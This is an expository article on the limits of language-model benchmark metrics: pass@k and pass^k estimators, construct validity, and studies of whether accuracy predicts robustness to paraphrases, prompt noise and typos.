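# Limits of language model evaluation metrics: robustness, sensitivity to errors and interpretability

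## What a benchmark score measures

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text in reply. Developers, buyers and regulators compare these models mainly by benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks with a rule for turning a model's answers into a score. The most common score is accuracy, the share of test items the model answers correctly in a single attempt. Companies cite accuracy when they advertise new models, and lawmakers have begun to rely on benchmarks too. In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues expect benchmarks to play a large part in how providers of high-risk systems comply with the EU AI Act's requirements on accuracy and robustness, and in how authorities decide which general-purpose models pose systemic risks.

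Accuracy measures only part of a model's performance. A model that answers a question correctly today may get it wrong tomorrow, or when the question is reworded. Two models that make the same number of mistakes may differ greatly in how much harm those mistakes would do. A correct answer also does not show whether the model reached it for the reasons it gives. Researchers disagree about how much of this needs to be measured separately and how much improves with accuracy anyway.

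### From answers to a number

An evaluator produces a score from test items, a model's outputs on them, a rule for marking the outputs, and a way of averaging the marks. Benchmarks vary most in the marking rule. The items usually come with an answer key, which contains the correct answers or the tests that decide whether an output is right. The harness is the software, prompts and settings the evaluator uses to run the benchmark.

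The simplest scoring rule is exact match, which gives an output 1 if it is identical to the stored answer and 0 otherwise. GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school maths word problems, is scored this way. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language model benchmarks and found that 81.3% used exact match and 40.7% used it alone.

Exact match works poorly when many different outputs are correct, as with computer programs. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, therefore marked programs by running them. Each of the 164 problems in their HumanEval benchmark has an average of 7.7 unit tests, which check whether the program returns the right result for a given input. A program counts as correct if it passes them all. They also found that correct and incorrect programs often got similar scores on BLEU, which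 measures how much a text overlaps with a reference text.

An agent, meaning a model that uses software tools as well as writing text, can be scored on what it changes. In the customer-service tasks of *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), an agent talks with a simulated customer and edits a shop's or an airline's database. A script then checks whether the database matches the single correct end state and whether the agent's messages contain the required information. The agent scores 1 if both checks pass and 0 otherwise.

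Longer pieces of work call for a rubric, a list of criteria that a good output meets. How much credit the scoring gives for partial success can change the result a lot. In *FinancialAuditBench*, Huang, Babu and colleagues (2026) had eleven models complete 45 audit workpapers eight times each, with about ten criteria per workpaper. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the eleven, met 95.84% of the criteria but met every criterion in only 69.17% of its attempts. The ranking also changes, as Gemini 3.8 Flash comes ninth by the share of criteria met but last by the share of attempts that met every criterion.

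Evaluators can also use an LLM judge, a language model that grades other models' outputs and makes mistakes of its own. Bean and colleagues found that 17.1% of the benchmarks used LLM judges.

### Repeated attempts: pass@k and pass^k

Most models generate text partly at random, so two attempts at the same task can end differently. Accuracy, also called pass@1, averages over this variation, while two other measures show its effects. Pass@k is the share of items that a model solves in at least one of k attempts, and pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the share it solves in all k. Chen and colleagues used pass@k for code. Yao and colleagues proposed pass^k for work such as customer service, where occasional success is of little use.

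Suppose a model solves some task with probability p. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and the chance of k successes in a row is p^k. Nobody knows p, so the evaluator runs the task n times, counts c successes, and estimates:

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k attempts out of the n. C(c, k) counts the picks that contain only successes, so pass^k is the fraction of picks in which every attempt succeeded. C(n−c, k) counts the picks that contain only failures, and subtracting their fraction from 1 gives the fraction of picks with at least one success. The evaluator computes the score for each task and averages over tasks.

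The simpler method of putting c/n in place of p in the earlier formulas gives the wrong answer on average. Take a task that a model solves half the time, with n = k = 2. The true pass^2 is 0.25. Two attempts give zero, one or two successes with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Squaring c/n yields 0, 0.25 or 1, which averages to 0.375. The estimator C(c, k)/C(n, k) yields 0, 0 or 1, which averages to the true value of 0.25. For pass@2, the simpler method gives an average that is too low, 0.625 instead of 0.75.

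The unbiased estimator for pass^k equals zero for any task with fewer than k successes. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) introduced Thinkingbox, a set of 507 business tasks, with 20 attempts at each. To avoid these zeros, it reports a simpler estimator that gives somewhat inflated figures.

Two hypothetical models show what the three measures detect. Model A always solves the same eight of ten tasks and never the other two. Model B solves each of the ten tasks with probability 0.8.

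| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (pass@1) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| pass^4 | 0.8 | 0.41 |
| pass@4 | 0.8 | 0.998 |

Repeating the tasks doesn't change A's results, so its pass^4 and pass@4 are both 0.8. For B, pass^4 is 0.8^4, or about 0.41, and pass@4 is 1 − 0.2^4, or about 0.998. A user who knows which two tasks A fails can avoid giving it those tasks. This doesn't work for B, which may fail any task on any attempt, but a user who can check B's work and ask again will almost always get a good answer within four tries. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, compute these measures for each task before averaging. The order matters because raising A's overall score of 0.8 to the fourth power would give 0.41, about half its real pass^4.

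Real models differ in the same way. On the audit workpapers, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 had similar single-attempt pass rates, 69.17% and 65.83%, but Opus passed all eight attempts on 44.44% of the tasks and Fable on only 31.11%. With the same accuracy as Opus, a model like A would have passed all eight attempts on 69% of the tasks and a model like B on about 5%. Opus falls between them, with nearly two thirds of its successes coming from tasks it passed every time.

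Which measure to use depends on what happens after a failure. Chen and colleagues point out that pass@k describes a situation in which an oracle that already knows the tests picks the best of k attempts. Codex-S, one of their code-writing models, solved 37.7% of the HumanEval problems at the first attempt and 77.5% when the unit tests were used to pick the best of 100. When the researchers instead picked the program to which the model gave the highest average probability, without using the tests, the figure was 44.5%. A high pass@k is therefore much less useful to someone who can't check the programs. *BC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of programming agents for business software, omits pass@k because success after many retries does not match the intended use. It reports the share of tasks that an agent solves in five runs out of five.

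The choice also affects whether a model appears to have improved. Milletarì and Kundu compared Qwen-3.8-27b on the Thinkingbox tasks before and after reinforcement fine-tuning, which is further training that rewards successful attempts. The mean pass rate rose in all five business settings, by 4 to 15 percentage points. At pass@5 the difference was no longer statistically significant, and at pass@20 the two versions scored almost the same. Training probably made the model succeed more often on tasks it could already solve occasionally and did little to help it solve others.

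When an evaluator wants to draw conclusions about tasks beyond the benchmark, more attempts at each task do not replace more tasks. For M tasks with N attempts at each, Milletarì and Kundu give the variance of the mean pass rate as τ²/M + q/(NM), where τ² is the variance of the success probability from task to task and q is the average of p(1 − p), the randomness within a task. Extra attempts shrink only the second term. In a simulation with 20 tasks and 20 attempts at each, they obtained a standard error of 0.073. Treating the 400 attempts as 400 separate tasks gave 0.025, which makes the result look almost three times as precise as it is. If the evaluator only wants to measure performance on those 20 tasks, more attempts are enough.

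### Construct validity

A precise score can still measure the wrong thing. A test has construct validity if it measures the property it is meant to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for traits that nobody can observe directly, such as personality, and "reasoning" and "safety" in a language model can't be observed directly either.

Bean and colleagues reviewed how benchmark makers handle the question of what a score measures. They started from 46,114 papers at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, none later than 2024, and kept the 2,189 whose titles or abstracts mentioned both benchmarks and language models. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, narrowed these to 522. A team of 29 experts then read the 522 papers, accepted 445, and answered 21 questions about each. Two reviewers coded a random sample of 46 papers, and their agreement was 0.524 on a scale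 where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This agreement is moderate, so the review's percentages are approximate.

Of the 445 benchmarks in the review, 78.2% define what they measure, but 47.8% of those definitions are contested. "Harmlessness", for example, has no agreed meaning. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks use uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, while 53.4% offer evidence of construct validity. The review excludes benchmarks that companies publish without peer review, so it provides little evidence about practice there.

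Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. Benchmark makers should:

- define the phenomenon
- measure that phenomenon and nothing else, for instance by checking whether a strict answer format is what trips models up
- choose items that represent the whole range of the task
- state the limits of any dataset they reuse
- prepare for contamination, which occurs when test items turn up in a model's training data
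- compare models with statistical methods
- analyse the errors that models make
- justify the validity of the benchmark.

They try the list on GSM8K and judge it a generally valid test of grade-school maths, but note that it has no error analysis and would benefit from reworded versions of its questions. They are more cautious about treating a GSM8K score as evidence about logical reasoning in general.

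For *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the resulting rankings. Two benchmarks that both measure reasoning should rank models similarly, and more similarly than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark do. Among capability benchmarks, rankings often agreed as well between different labels as within one. Safety benchmarks with the same label often agreed only weakly. The accuracy score of BBQ, a test for social bias, ranked models more as reasoning benchmarks do than as other bias benchmarks do, yet it is often the only bias figure in the announcement of a new commercial model. Desai and colleagues do not conclude that every mismatch means a bad test, since two benchmarks may define a loose word like "reasoning" in different and equally defensible ways.

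Researchers disagree about what would show that a test is valid. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) distinguishes three accounts. The first defines a property by its relations to other properties, and considers a test valid if its scores correlate with other measurements as those relations predict. The comparison of rankings by Desai and colleagues is similar to this approach. The second, which the psychologist Samuel Messick advanced in 1989, bases validity on the evidence and assumptions that connect a score with a particular interpretation and use. The third, which is the most demanding, requires that the property exists and helps to cause the scores.

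### Three gaps

Even a valid and precise accuracy figure leaves three properties unmeasured. The first is robustness, which is how well performance holds up under perturbations, meaning changes to an item or its surroundings that should not change the right answer, such as a paraphrase. An ordinary benchmark contains each question in only one wording. Pass^k measures consistency rather than robustness because it repeats the same item, so a model could solve a problem in all of a hundred attempts and still fail on a paraphrase of it.

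Error sensitivity can mean whether a score falls when an output contains a mistake, or whether it falls further for a worse mistake. Often the score does not fall at all, because a marking rule covers only what its makers thought to check. Huang and colleagues warn that a workpaper can pass their rubric and still contain errors elsewhere. In τ-bench, an agent can earn full marks for processing a return without the explicit customer confirmation that the shop's policy requires. When every item earns either 0 or 1, the score also cannot reflect how serious a mistake is, so failing an item over a misspelt name lowers it as much as failing one over a payment to the wrong account.

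Interpretability here means whether anyone can tell what led a model to its answer. When a benchmark scores only the answer, a memorised solution gets the same score as a sound derivation. Eriksson and colleagues cite an earlier survey that listed "neglect of model interpretability" among the gaps in machine learning evaluation.

In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM), Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) made an early and broad attempt to report more than accuracy. They evaluated 30 models on 16 core scenarios with seven kinds of measure, including robustness and calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. They filled in 98 of the 112 combinations of scenario and measure. To test robustness, they added typos and changed capital letters, then counted the model's worst result on each item. They left out interpretability because measuring it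 takes more access than sending a model text and reading the reply. Accuracy and robustness correlated strongly across the scenarios, with some sharp exceptions. On NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, TNLG v2 had the third-highest accuracy at 72.6%, but its score fell to 38.9% when the text was altered.

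## The argument that accuracy is enough

Accuracy and robustness rose together in most of the HELM scenarios, which suggests that a model accurate enough at a task doesn't need a separate test of how it handles reworded questions. Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) defend this position in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*. They argue that robustness depends mainly on how difficult a task is for a model. On their account, a question that is easy for a model stays easy however the user phrases it, much as someone who knows the capital of France can name it however the question is worded, and a model whose answer changes with the wording has not yet mastered the task.

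On this view, earlier research made models look more fragile than they are because it mostly tested robustness on hard problems. Tasks that models solved long ago received little attention, although companies could use models most safely for these tasks. As accuracy on harder tasks approaches 100%, models should become robust on them too, even if nobody works on robustness separately. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues conclude that researchers can put less effort into measuring robustness, and that very high accuracy on a task is a sign that a model is ready to be used for it. They also accept that most leading benchmarks still test tasks on which models are unstable, so models are probably not ready for sensitive uses that involve those tasks.

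### Testing 24 versions of each question

The researchers ran nine open-weight models, which anyone can download, on 100 questions from each of six datasets.

| Dataset | Task | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Decide whether a film review is positive or negative | 97% |
| BoolQ | Answer yes/no questions about a passage | 92% |
| MMLU | Answer multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects | 76% |
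| RewardBench | Judge which of two answers is better | 73% |
| MMLU-Pro | Answer harder questions of the MMLU type | 61% |
| GPQA | Answer graduate-level science questions | 45% |

Each model answered each question under 24 conditions, which combined two wordings of the prompt, two numbers of worked examples (two or four), three noise settings and two temperatures. Temperature controls the randomness in the model's choice of words. The noise settings were no noise, every space replaced with a different character such as a tab, and random strings added at the beginning and end. The experiment took 129,600 model runs.

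The measure of robustness is strict. For question i, let c_i be 1 if all 24 outputs agree and 0 if any of them differs. Robustness on a dataset D is the average:

robustness = (1/|D|) Σ c_i

A question therefore counts as unstable if even one of its 24 outputs differs from the rest. The measure does not depend on whether the outputs are right, so a model that gives the same wrong answer 24 times counts as robust on that question. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues chose this measure to keep robustness as independent of accuracy as possible.

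Across 54 pairs of accuracy and robustness scores, from nine models on six datasets, accuracy explained 92.4% of the variance in robustness. A 10-point increase in accuracy was associated with an increase of about 10.5 points in robustness. On IMDB, where the models were 95–97% accurate, robustness ranged from 81% to 94%. Two other measures, based on how much the scores varied between versions, showed similar trends.

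No single type of change had much effect on average accuracy. The largest effect, on RewardBench, accounted for about 0.5% of the variation in scores. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues therefore treat the types of change as interchangeable sources of noise. But their design does not separate that noise from the models' own randomness. The models never answered exactly the same prompt twice at the same temperature, so some of the disagreement between versions might have appeared without any change to the question.

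### How much agreement to expect by chance

A model that is nearly always right will also agree with itself much of the time. To see how much of the result this explains, Ashury-Tahan and colleagues calculated a random baseline, p^k, which is the probability of k successes in a row. They set p to the model's accuracy and treated the 24 versions as independent attempts. The baseline is about 0.38 for an accuracy of 0.96, but only about 0.005 for an accuracy of 0.8.

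On IMDB the baseline was between 33% and 54%, and the models exceeded it by 43.4 points on average. On BoolQ the average gap was 62.9 points.

The models' errors were concentrated on a small number of reviews, and the models answered the rest correctly in every version. High accuracy alone does not guarantee this. A model with 96% accuracy gives 96 wrong answers on 100 reviews in 24 versions each. If each wrong answer fell on a different review, only four reviews would receive the same answer in all 24 versions.

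The baseline is easy to beat, though, because it assumes that all tasks are equally hard for a model, as they are for the hypothetical Model B. Model A, with the same accuracy of 0.8, would have a robustness of at least 80%, while the baseline would be 0.5%. Beating the baseline shows that errors cluster on particular questions. The evidence that accuracy predicts robustness comes from the regression across models and datasets.

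### Evidence from questions about tables

The six datasets all ask for short answers that a program can match exactly. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues used *The Mighty ToRR* (2025), a benchmark they had built earlier with other researchers, to examine a different kind of task. ToRR covers six tasks in ten datasets, all about tables, and presents the tables in several formats and with perturbations. Most of the tasks require the model to write text. Its robustness score is 1 minus the gap between a model's best and worst scores on versions of the same example, averaged over the examples.

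Across the datasets in ToRR, average performance and robustness had a correlation of 0.91. On WikiTableQuestions, most models scored 80–90%, with robustness of roughly 75%. On FinQA, which is harder and involves financial calculations, typical scores were about 40%, with robustness of about 50%. Models from different companies could also have very similar results. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash both scored 43% on FinQA, with robustness of 56% and 57%.

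Llama 3.1 8B is an exception to this pattern on FinQA. It scored only 4% but had a robustness of 63%, the highest of the 14 models. ToRR bases robustness on the gap between a model's best and worst scores across versions of an example, so a model that fails every version counts as robust. High robustness is therefore desirable only when accuracy is also high, and supporters of the accuracy view can fairly argue that robustness alone is less useful than accuracy alone.

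### Exceptions and limits

The clearest exception in the main experiment is a pair of OpenAI models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. They scored within one point of each other on BoolQ, at about 94%, but the larger model was robust on 78% of the questions and the smaller one on 56%. That gap is too large to attribute to sampling error, even with only 100 questions. On MMLU, a six-point difference in accuracy came with a 40% difference in robustness. Similarly, in ToRR, Qwen2 72B and Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 86% and 85% on WikiTableQuestions, but their robustness was 75% and 61%.

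Ashury-Tahan and colleagues mention the gpt-oss models and consider such differences small beside the overall trend. But much of that trend comes from differences between datasets, since average accuracy ranges from 45% on GPQA to 97% on IMDB. The results strongly support the claim that models are more robust on tasks where they score higher. They give weaker support for using accuracy to choose the more robust of two similarly accurate models on the same task, a choice buyers often face.

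The paper states several limits to its conclusions. The researchers ran no closed models because of the cost, although the ToRR results include some from 2024. They used only light changes to the prompt that preserve its meaning. They did not test deliberate attacks or agents that use tools, where it remains disputed whether accuracy is as good a guide.

"High accuracy" also has to mean nearly perfect accuracy. Even on IMDB, the least robust model changed its output at least once on 19% of the reviews. This may not matter to a company that wants a rough count of favourable reviews, but it would matter if each output decided something important for one person.

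### Rankings can survive when scores fall

Another defence of accuracy is that models keep the same ranking even when their scores change with the test. If rewording the questions lowers every model's score by about five points, the best model still scores highest.

This idea has a long history in image recognition. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht and colleagues (2019) built a new test set for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, by closely following the original procedure. Accuracy fell by 11–14%, but models that had done better on the old test also did better on the new one, and the gaps between them were larger.

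*ImageNot* (Salaudeen and Hardt, 2024) tested a much bigger change. Its dataset matches ImageNet in size, with 1,000 categories of 1,000 images each, but the categories are different and the images come from the web, with no human labelling. Salaudeen and Hardt trained nine model designs on it from scratch. Accuracies ran from roughly 40% to 60%, compared with 57% to 85% on ImageNet, but the designs ranked in the same order, and each improved on earlier ones by about as much as it had on ImageNet. Salaudeen and Hardt say this stability supports benchmarks as a tool for scientific progress, but should not be assumed to extend to benchmarks as measures of what a model can do.

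Moritz Hardt, one of the two researchers, writes in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an article for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, that accuracy figures do not carry over from one dataset to another, even a similar one. He calls rankings the "primary scientific export" of benchmarks because they do carry over to a surprising degree.

Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, tested whether rankings of language models hold when the questions are paraphrased. They took almost 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks, had GPT-4o mini write five paraphrases of each, and gave all the versions to 34 models. They always used the model's most probable answer, so differences between versions were not due to chance. On average, a model chose the same option for all six wordings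 of around 70–85% of questions.

The researchers made 1,000 versions of each benchmark, picking one of the six wordings at random for each question. Most models did worse on these versions than on the original. On MMLU, 28 models scored lower, five stayed about the same and one improved.

The rankings hardly changed. Lunardi and colleagues compared them using Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings have a τ of 1. On all six benchmarks τ was above 0.9, so at least 95% of pairs kept their order.

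This is good evidence that paraphrasing doesn't change the order of clearly unequal models, but it is less informative about the top models. The 34 models ranged from 24% to 87% in average accuracy, so most pairs were far apart, but each of the top five was only about a percentage point ahead of the next. A few swaps among those five would barely change τ. The size of the drop in scores is also uncertain, because Lunardi and colleagues had not checked the paraphrases by hand, and a paraphrase that changes a question's meaning also lowers scores.

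Their results also suggest that the link between accuracy and robustness holds only for larger models. Among models with more than about 15 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), the correlation between accuracy and consistency across wordings was 0.79. Among smaller models it was −0.51. Several of the weakest models had exactly the same scores as one another on all six benchmarks, close to the 25% expected from guessing, as would happen if they always picked the same option number. A model that did this would be perfectly consistent but no more accurate than guessing. The negative correlation is therefore only a weak objection to Ashury-Tahan and colleagues, who base their case on tasks that models have mastered.

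### Rankings from one benchmark to another

Paraphrasing keeps the task the same, but when the task changes, rankings of language models are much less stable than rankings of image models were. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) ranked 61 models on 24 benchmarks and found an average τ of 0.52 between benchmarks, so roughly one pair of models in four changed order from one benchmark to another. Rankings often differed even between benchmarks in the same subject, and the average τ for mathematics was 0.55.

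One likely reason is that image researchers trained every design on the same data, while language models are trained on different and often secret collections of text. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) argue that one family of models may seem better than another only because its developers trained it more on material resembling the test.

Zhang and colleagues tried to remove this advantage by fine-tuning each model on the same training examples for a benchmark before testing it. Agreement increased for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks, and the average τ rose from 0.52 to 0.76. In mathematics it reached 0.84. The models had at most 14 billion parameters. The method also requires training data and permission to fine-tune, which some companies are reluctant to give. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) removes the need for training data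 and reports a similar improvement in agreement between GSM8K and MathQA, another mathematics test.

Combining many benchmarks into one overall ranking does not solve the problem. Hardt compares this to an election with benchmarks as the voters and models as the candidates. He notes that adding weak models to a popular multi-task benchmark can change the order of the strongest models.

### Choosing a model and deciding whether to use it

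Which ranking is useful depends on how a company plans to use the model. A company that will fine-tune a model on its own data should care most about how good the model can become, which is what Zhang and colleagues designed their ranking to measure. For a company that will use a model as it is and needs to know how it performs now, they recommend ordinary testing.

A model's rank is not enough to decide whether to use it, because that decision depends on how often the model fails in actual use and how many failures its users can accept. Mistral-Large-Instruct-2411, the best of the 34 models that Lunardi and colleagues tested, averaged 87% on the original questions. Even if it ranked first under every rewording, it could still be wrong too often for a hospital.

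## The argument for repeating and rephrasing each question

Other researchers ask each question several times and in several forms, and count the questions a model gets right every time. They object to average accuracy because it can stay almost the same while the answers to many individual questions change. They don't dispute that more accurate models tend to be more robust.

### From CheckList to GSM-Symbolic

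*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) traces the principle to Ribeiro and colleagues (2020), who formalised it in CheckList, a method for testing how language software behaves. An invariance test changes an input in a way that should not affect the output, and counts any change in the output as a failure.

Later studies found many such failures. According to Faghih and colleagues, Elazar and colleagues (2021) showed that language models often gave inconsistent answers to paraphrased factual questions. Sclar and colleagues (2023) changed only the formatting of prompts and found that accuracy varied by up to 76 percentage points, though this maximum doesn't show the usual effect. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues later made light changes to prompts, which barely affected average accuracy.

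*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned questions from GSM8K into templates, so that the same problem could appear with different numbers. Model performance varied widely when small details changed or when a problem contained an irrelevant clause. Changing the numbers usually changes the correct answer, so this part of the test measures whether a model can solve the same kind of problem again. Paraphrasing a question is a narrower test of whether the model gives the same answer again.

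Since then, researchers have mostly measured how rewording affects average scores, often on multiple-choice questions. Lunardi and colleagues, for example, found that paraphrasing lowers scores but leaves rankings almost unchanged. Faghih and colleagues instead examined results on individual questions for which a model has to write its own answer.

### How an invariance test works

An evaluator writes variants of each question, checks that they still have the same meaning, runs the model on all of them, and compares the results question by question. Faghih and colleagues did this with samples from two datasets that test factual knowledge, SimpleQA (1,129 questions) and TruthfulQA (511), and two that contain maths problems, GSM8K (989) and MATH-500 (152).

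GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote the paraphrases. Each request included a hint about how to vary the text, such as reordering the clauses, using safe synonyms or adopting a casual tone.

The researchers then applied three filters to the paraphrases. First, they dropped any paraphrase that shared 80% or more of its words with the original, since a near-copy tests very little. Next, they used GPT-4.1-mini to check whether the remaining ones had the same meaning and assumptions as the original. Finally, they used a different model, trained to recognise when one sentence follows from another, to check that the original and the paraphrase implied each other. On GSM8K, an average of 8.4 paraphrases per question passed all three filters.

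Five human annotators also judged whether the two questions in each of about 1,250 pairs asked exactly the same thing. They agreed with the automatic filters on 92.4% of the pairs from GSM8K and 98.0% of those from TruthfulQA, with the other two datasets in between.

Faghih and colleagues removed the randomness from how the models choose words, so differences between a model's answers to two versions of a question should come from the question's wording.

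The last step is the comparison. Suppose a model answers four questions, each in its original wording and in four paraphrases:

| Question | Original | Paraphrase 1 | Paraphrase 2 | Paraphrase 3 | Paraphrase 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | right | right | right | right |
| B | right | wrong | wrong | wrong | right |
| C | wrong | right | right | right | wrong |
| D | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |

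The model gets two of the four original questions right, so its ordinary accuracy is 50%. Its average paraphrase accuracy, which is the share of right answers for each question averaged over all questions, is also 50%. Marking each question by its most common result gives 50% again. On these three figures, rewording has no effect. Faghih and colleagues add measures that do register the change:

- The mismatch rate is the share of questions on which the result for the original wording differs from the most common result. Here it is 50%, because B and C both switch.
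- The non-determinism rate is the share of questions that receive at least two different results across the wordings. This is also 50%.
- Accuracy on all wordings counts a question only if the model gets every version right. Only A qualifies, which gives 25%.
- Accuracy on any wording counts a question if the model gets at least one version right. A, B and C qualify, which gives 75%.

Another of their measures estimates the probability that two people who ask the same question in different words would get different results. If P_l is the share of wordings that get result l, this probability is 1 − Σ P_l². For question B, with two right answers out of five, it is 1 − (0.4² + 0.6²), or 0.48.

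The share of questions a model answers correctly in every wording resembles pass^k, and the share it answers correctly in at least one wording resembles pass@k, with new wordings in place of repeated attempts. Adding paraphrases can never raise the first figure or lower the second, just as adding attempts can never raise pass^k or lower pass@k. Results from two studies are therefore hard to compare unless both used about the same number of paraphrases.

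### Stable averages, unstable answers

Faghih and colleagues tested four OpenAI models and nine open-weight Llama and Qwen models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Rewording usually moved a model's average accuracy by no more than five points, and never by more than 7.3. Results for individual questions changed far more often. The mismatch rate reached just over 23%, and the non-determinism rate 47.55%.

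Qwen-3 1.7B is an extreme case of changes cancelling out. On TruthfulQA it scored 16.9% both on the original questions and by majority vote, yet the two methods gave different results on 23.12% of the questions.

GPT-4.1, the strongest of the 13 on factual questions, was steadier:

| Dataset | Original accuracy | Average paraphrase accuracy | Mismatch rate | Non-determinism rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
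| SimpleQA | 38.3% | 37.4% | 13.9% | 29.7% |
| TruthfulQA | 76.3% | 73.7% | 9.1% | 21.0% |
| GSM8K | 94.0% | 89.7% | 3.1% | 15.1% |
| MATH-500 | 94.4% | 90.5% | 4.9% | 7.7% |

The model's answers changed least on the two datasets where it was most accurate, as Ashury-Tahan and colleagues would predict. But a company that saw only its 94% accuracy on GSM8K would probably not guess that about one question in seven got conflicting results.

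For the two factual datasets, the researchers sorted answers into correct, incorrect and not attempted, so a switch from a wrong answer to "I don't know" counts as a mismatch even though neither response was correct. Qwen-3 1.7B had a non-determinism rate of 47% on SimpleQA but answered only about 1% of the questions correctly, so nearly all of its switching must have been between wrong answers and no answer. Users may well care about that difference, but these switches don't show the model giving a correct answer once and failing to repeat it.

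Accuracy on any wording was in some cases about 30 points higher than accuracy on the original wording. Faghih and colleagues conclude that models often have the relevant knowledge but fail to retrieve it under some wordings. They argue that a lucky guess is unlikely when a model has to write out a fact or a number, because there are so many possible answers. This argument is convincing for an obscure date but weaker for a question with only two or three plausible answers, since nine wordings give a model whose answers vary nine chances to be right.

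They also tried to use this hidden knowledge by having seven models paraphrase each SimpleQA question before answering. Six of the seven gave more correct answers, but the improvement came with more wrong answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo went from 9.2% to 12.3% correct, while its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2% because it mostly stopped declining to answer. GPT-4.1 did better, with 2.4 points more correct answers and almost no increase in wrong ones.

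Faghih and colleagues compared six sizes of Qwen 3, with and without a long chain of thought, which is reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. Greater size and longer reasoning each improved both accuracy and consistency, but neither removed the instability. The researchers accept that accuracy on the original wording is a sound guide to how models compare on average, so their objection to relying on accuracy concerns individual answers.

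Faghih and colleagues point out that people phrase questions differently depending on their command of the language, their dialect and their background, so a model that is sensitive to wording could serve some groups worse. This is a good reason to test wording, but their experiment doesn't show that the harm occurs, because they used fluent paraphrases written by GPT-4.1-mini and did not compare phrasings from different groups of people.

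### Faulty paraphrases and older models

An invariance test assumes that all versions of a question have the same right answer. If a paraphrase drops a condition from a maths problem and so changes the answer, a model that answers both versions correctly looks inconsistent.

This could have affected the GSM8K results considerably. The annotators disagreed with the filters on 7.6% of the pairs from that dataset. If every disagreement meant a faulty paraphrase, and the faulty ones were spread at random, about half of the questions would have at least one. This estimate is pessimistic, because some of those faults would not change the answer and annotators make mistakes too. Even so, accuracy on all wordings and the non-determinism rate are fragile, because one bad paraphrase can change the result for a question.

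The scores also fit this explanation. Average accuracy fell by 3.3 to 6.4 points on the GSM8K paraphrases across all 13 models. GPT-4.1's average fell by 4.3 points, but its majority-vote accuracy fell by only 0.4, so its mistakes must have come mainly from a minority of the wordings of each question. Either a few faulty paraphrases or a few valid but unusually hard-to-follow wordings would produce this pattern.

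Faghih and colleagues repeated the GSM8K analysis with a stricter filter, which kept a paraphrase only if GPT-5 also accepted it. Agreement with the human annotators rose to about 97.7%. The mismatch rate fell from 3.09% to 1.98% for GPT-4.1 and from 2.66% to 1.35% for GPT-4.1-mini, but stayed at just under 13% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Poor paraphrases therefore probably explain a third to a half of the two stronger models' mismatches and almost none of GPT-3.5 Turbo's. The researchers report that a substantial gap remained between accuracy on at least one wording and accuracy on all wordings.

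Contamination is another possible reason for the lower scores, since a model that has memorised a test question may fail when the wording changes. Faghih and colleagues reply that models also failed original questions and then answered paraphrases correctly, which memorisation cannot explain. On TruthfulQA, five of the 13 models did better on average after rewording. Memorisation could still account for part of the uniform drop on GSM8K.

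The age of the tested models is a more serious limit. GPT-4.1 and Qwen 3 were no longer the newest when the study appeared, and the researchers used GPT-5 to check paraphrases but did not test it. Larger models and models that reason at length changed their answers less often, so the 23% and 47% figures are probably too high for the leading models of 2026 on similar questions.

### Typing errors and altered answer choices

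People also mistype questions. In *LANTERN*, Kodavali and Singh (2026) tested 12 open-weight models on questions with typing errors in 10%, 30% or 50% of the words. Each error was a wrong, doubled or missing letter.

On MMLU, a broad set of academic questions, accuracy fell as errors became more frequent. Phi-3.5-mini's accuracy fell the most, by 10.6% for wrong letters and 8.85% for missing ones. When Kodavali and Singh generated the MMLU errors three times with different random choices, the results varied by about one point or less, so the random placement of errors doesn't explain a drop that large.

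The pattern was much less regular elsewhere. Two small Gemma models held steady or improved on MMLU-Pro, the harder version of MMLU. Results on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, showed no clear trend. Kodavali and Singh suggest that the difficulty of GPQA outweighs the effect of the typing errors. Small models may also score so close to guessing on it that they have little accuracy to lose. On MuSR, a set of reasoning problems built on stories, Phi-4 had the biggest drop, 9.79%, though it was one of the largest models they tested. They found no clear link between size and robustness. But all the models had 14 billion parameters or fewer, and Lunardi and colleagues found that accuracy and consistency went together only above roughly that size.

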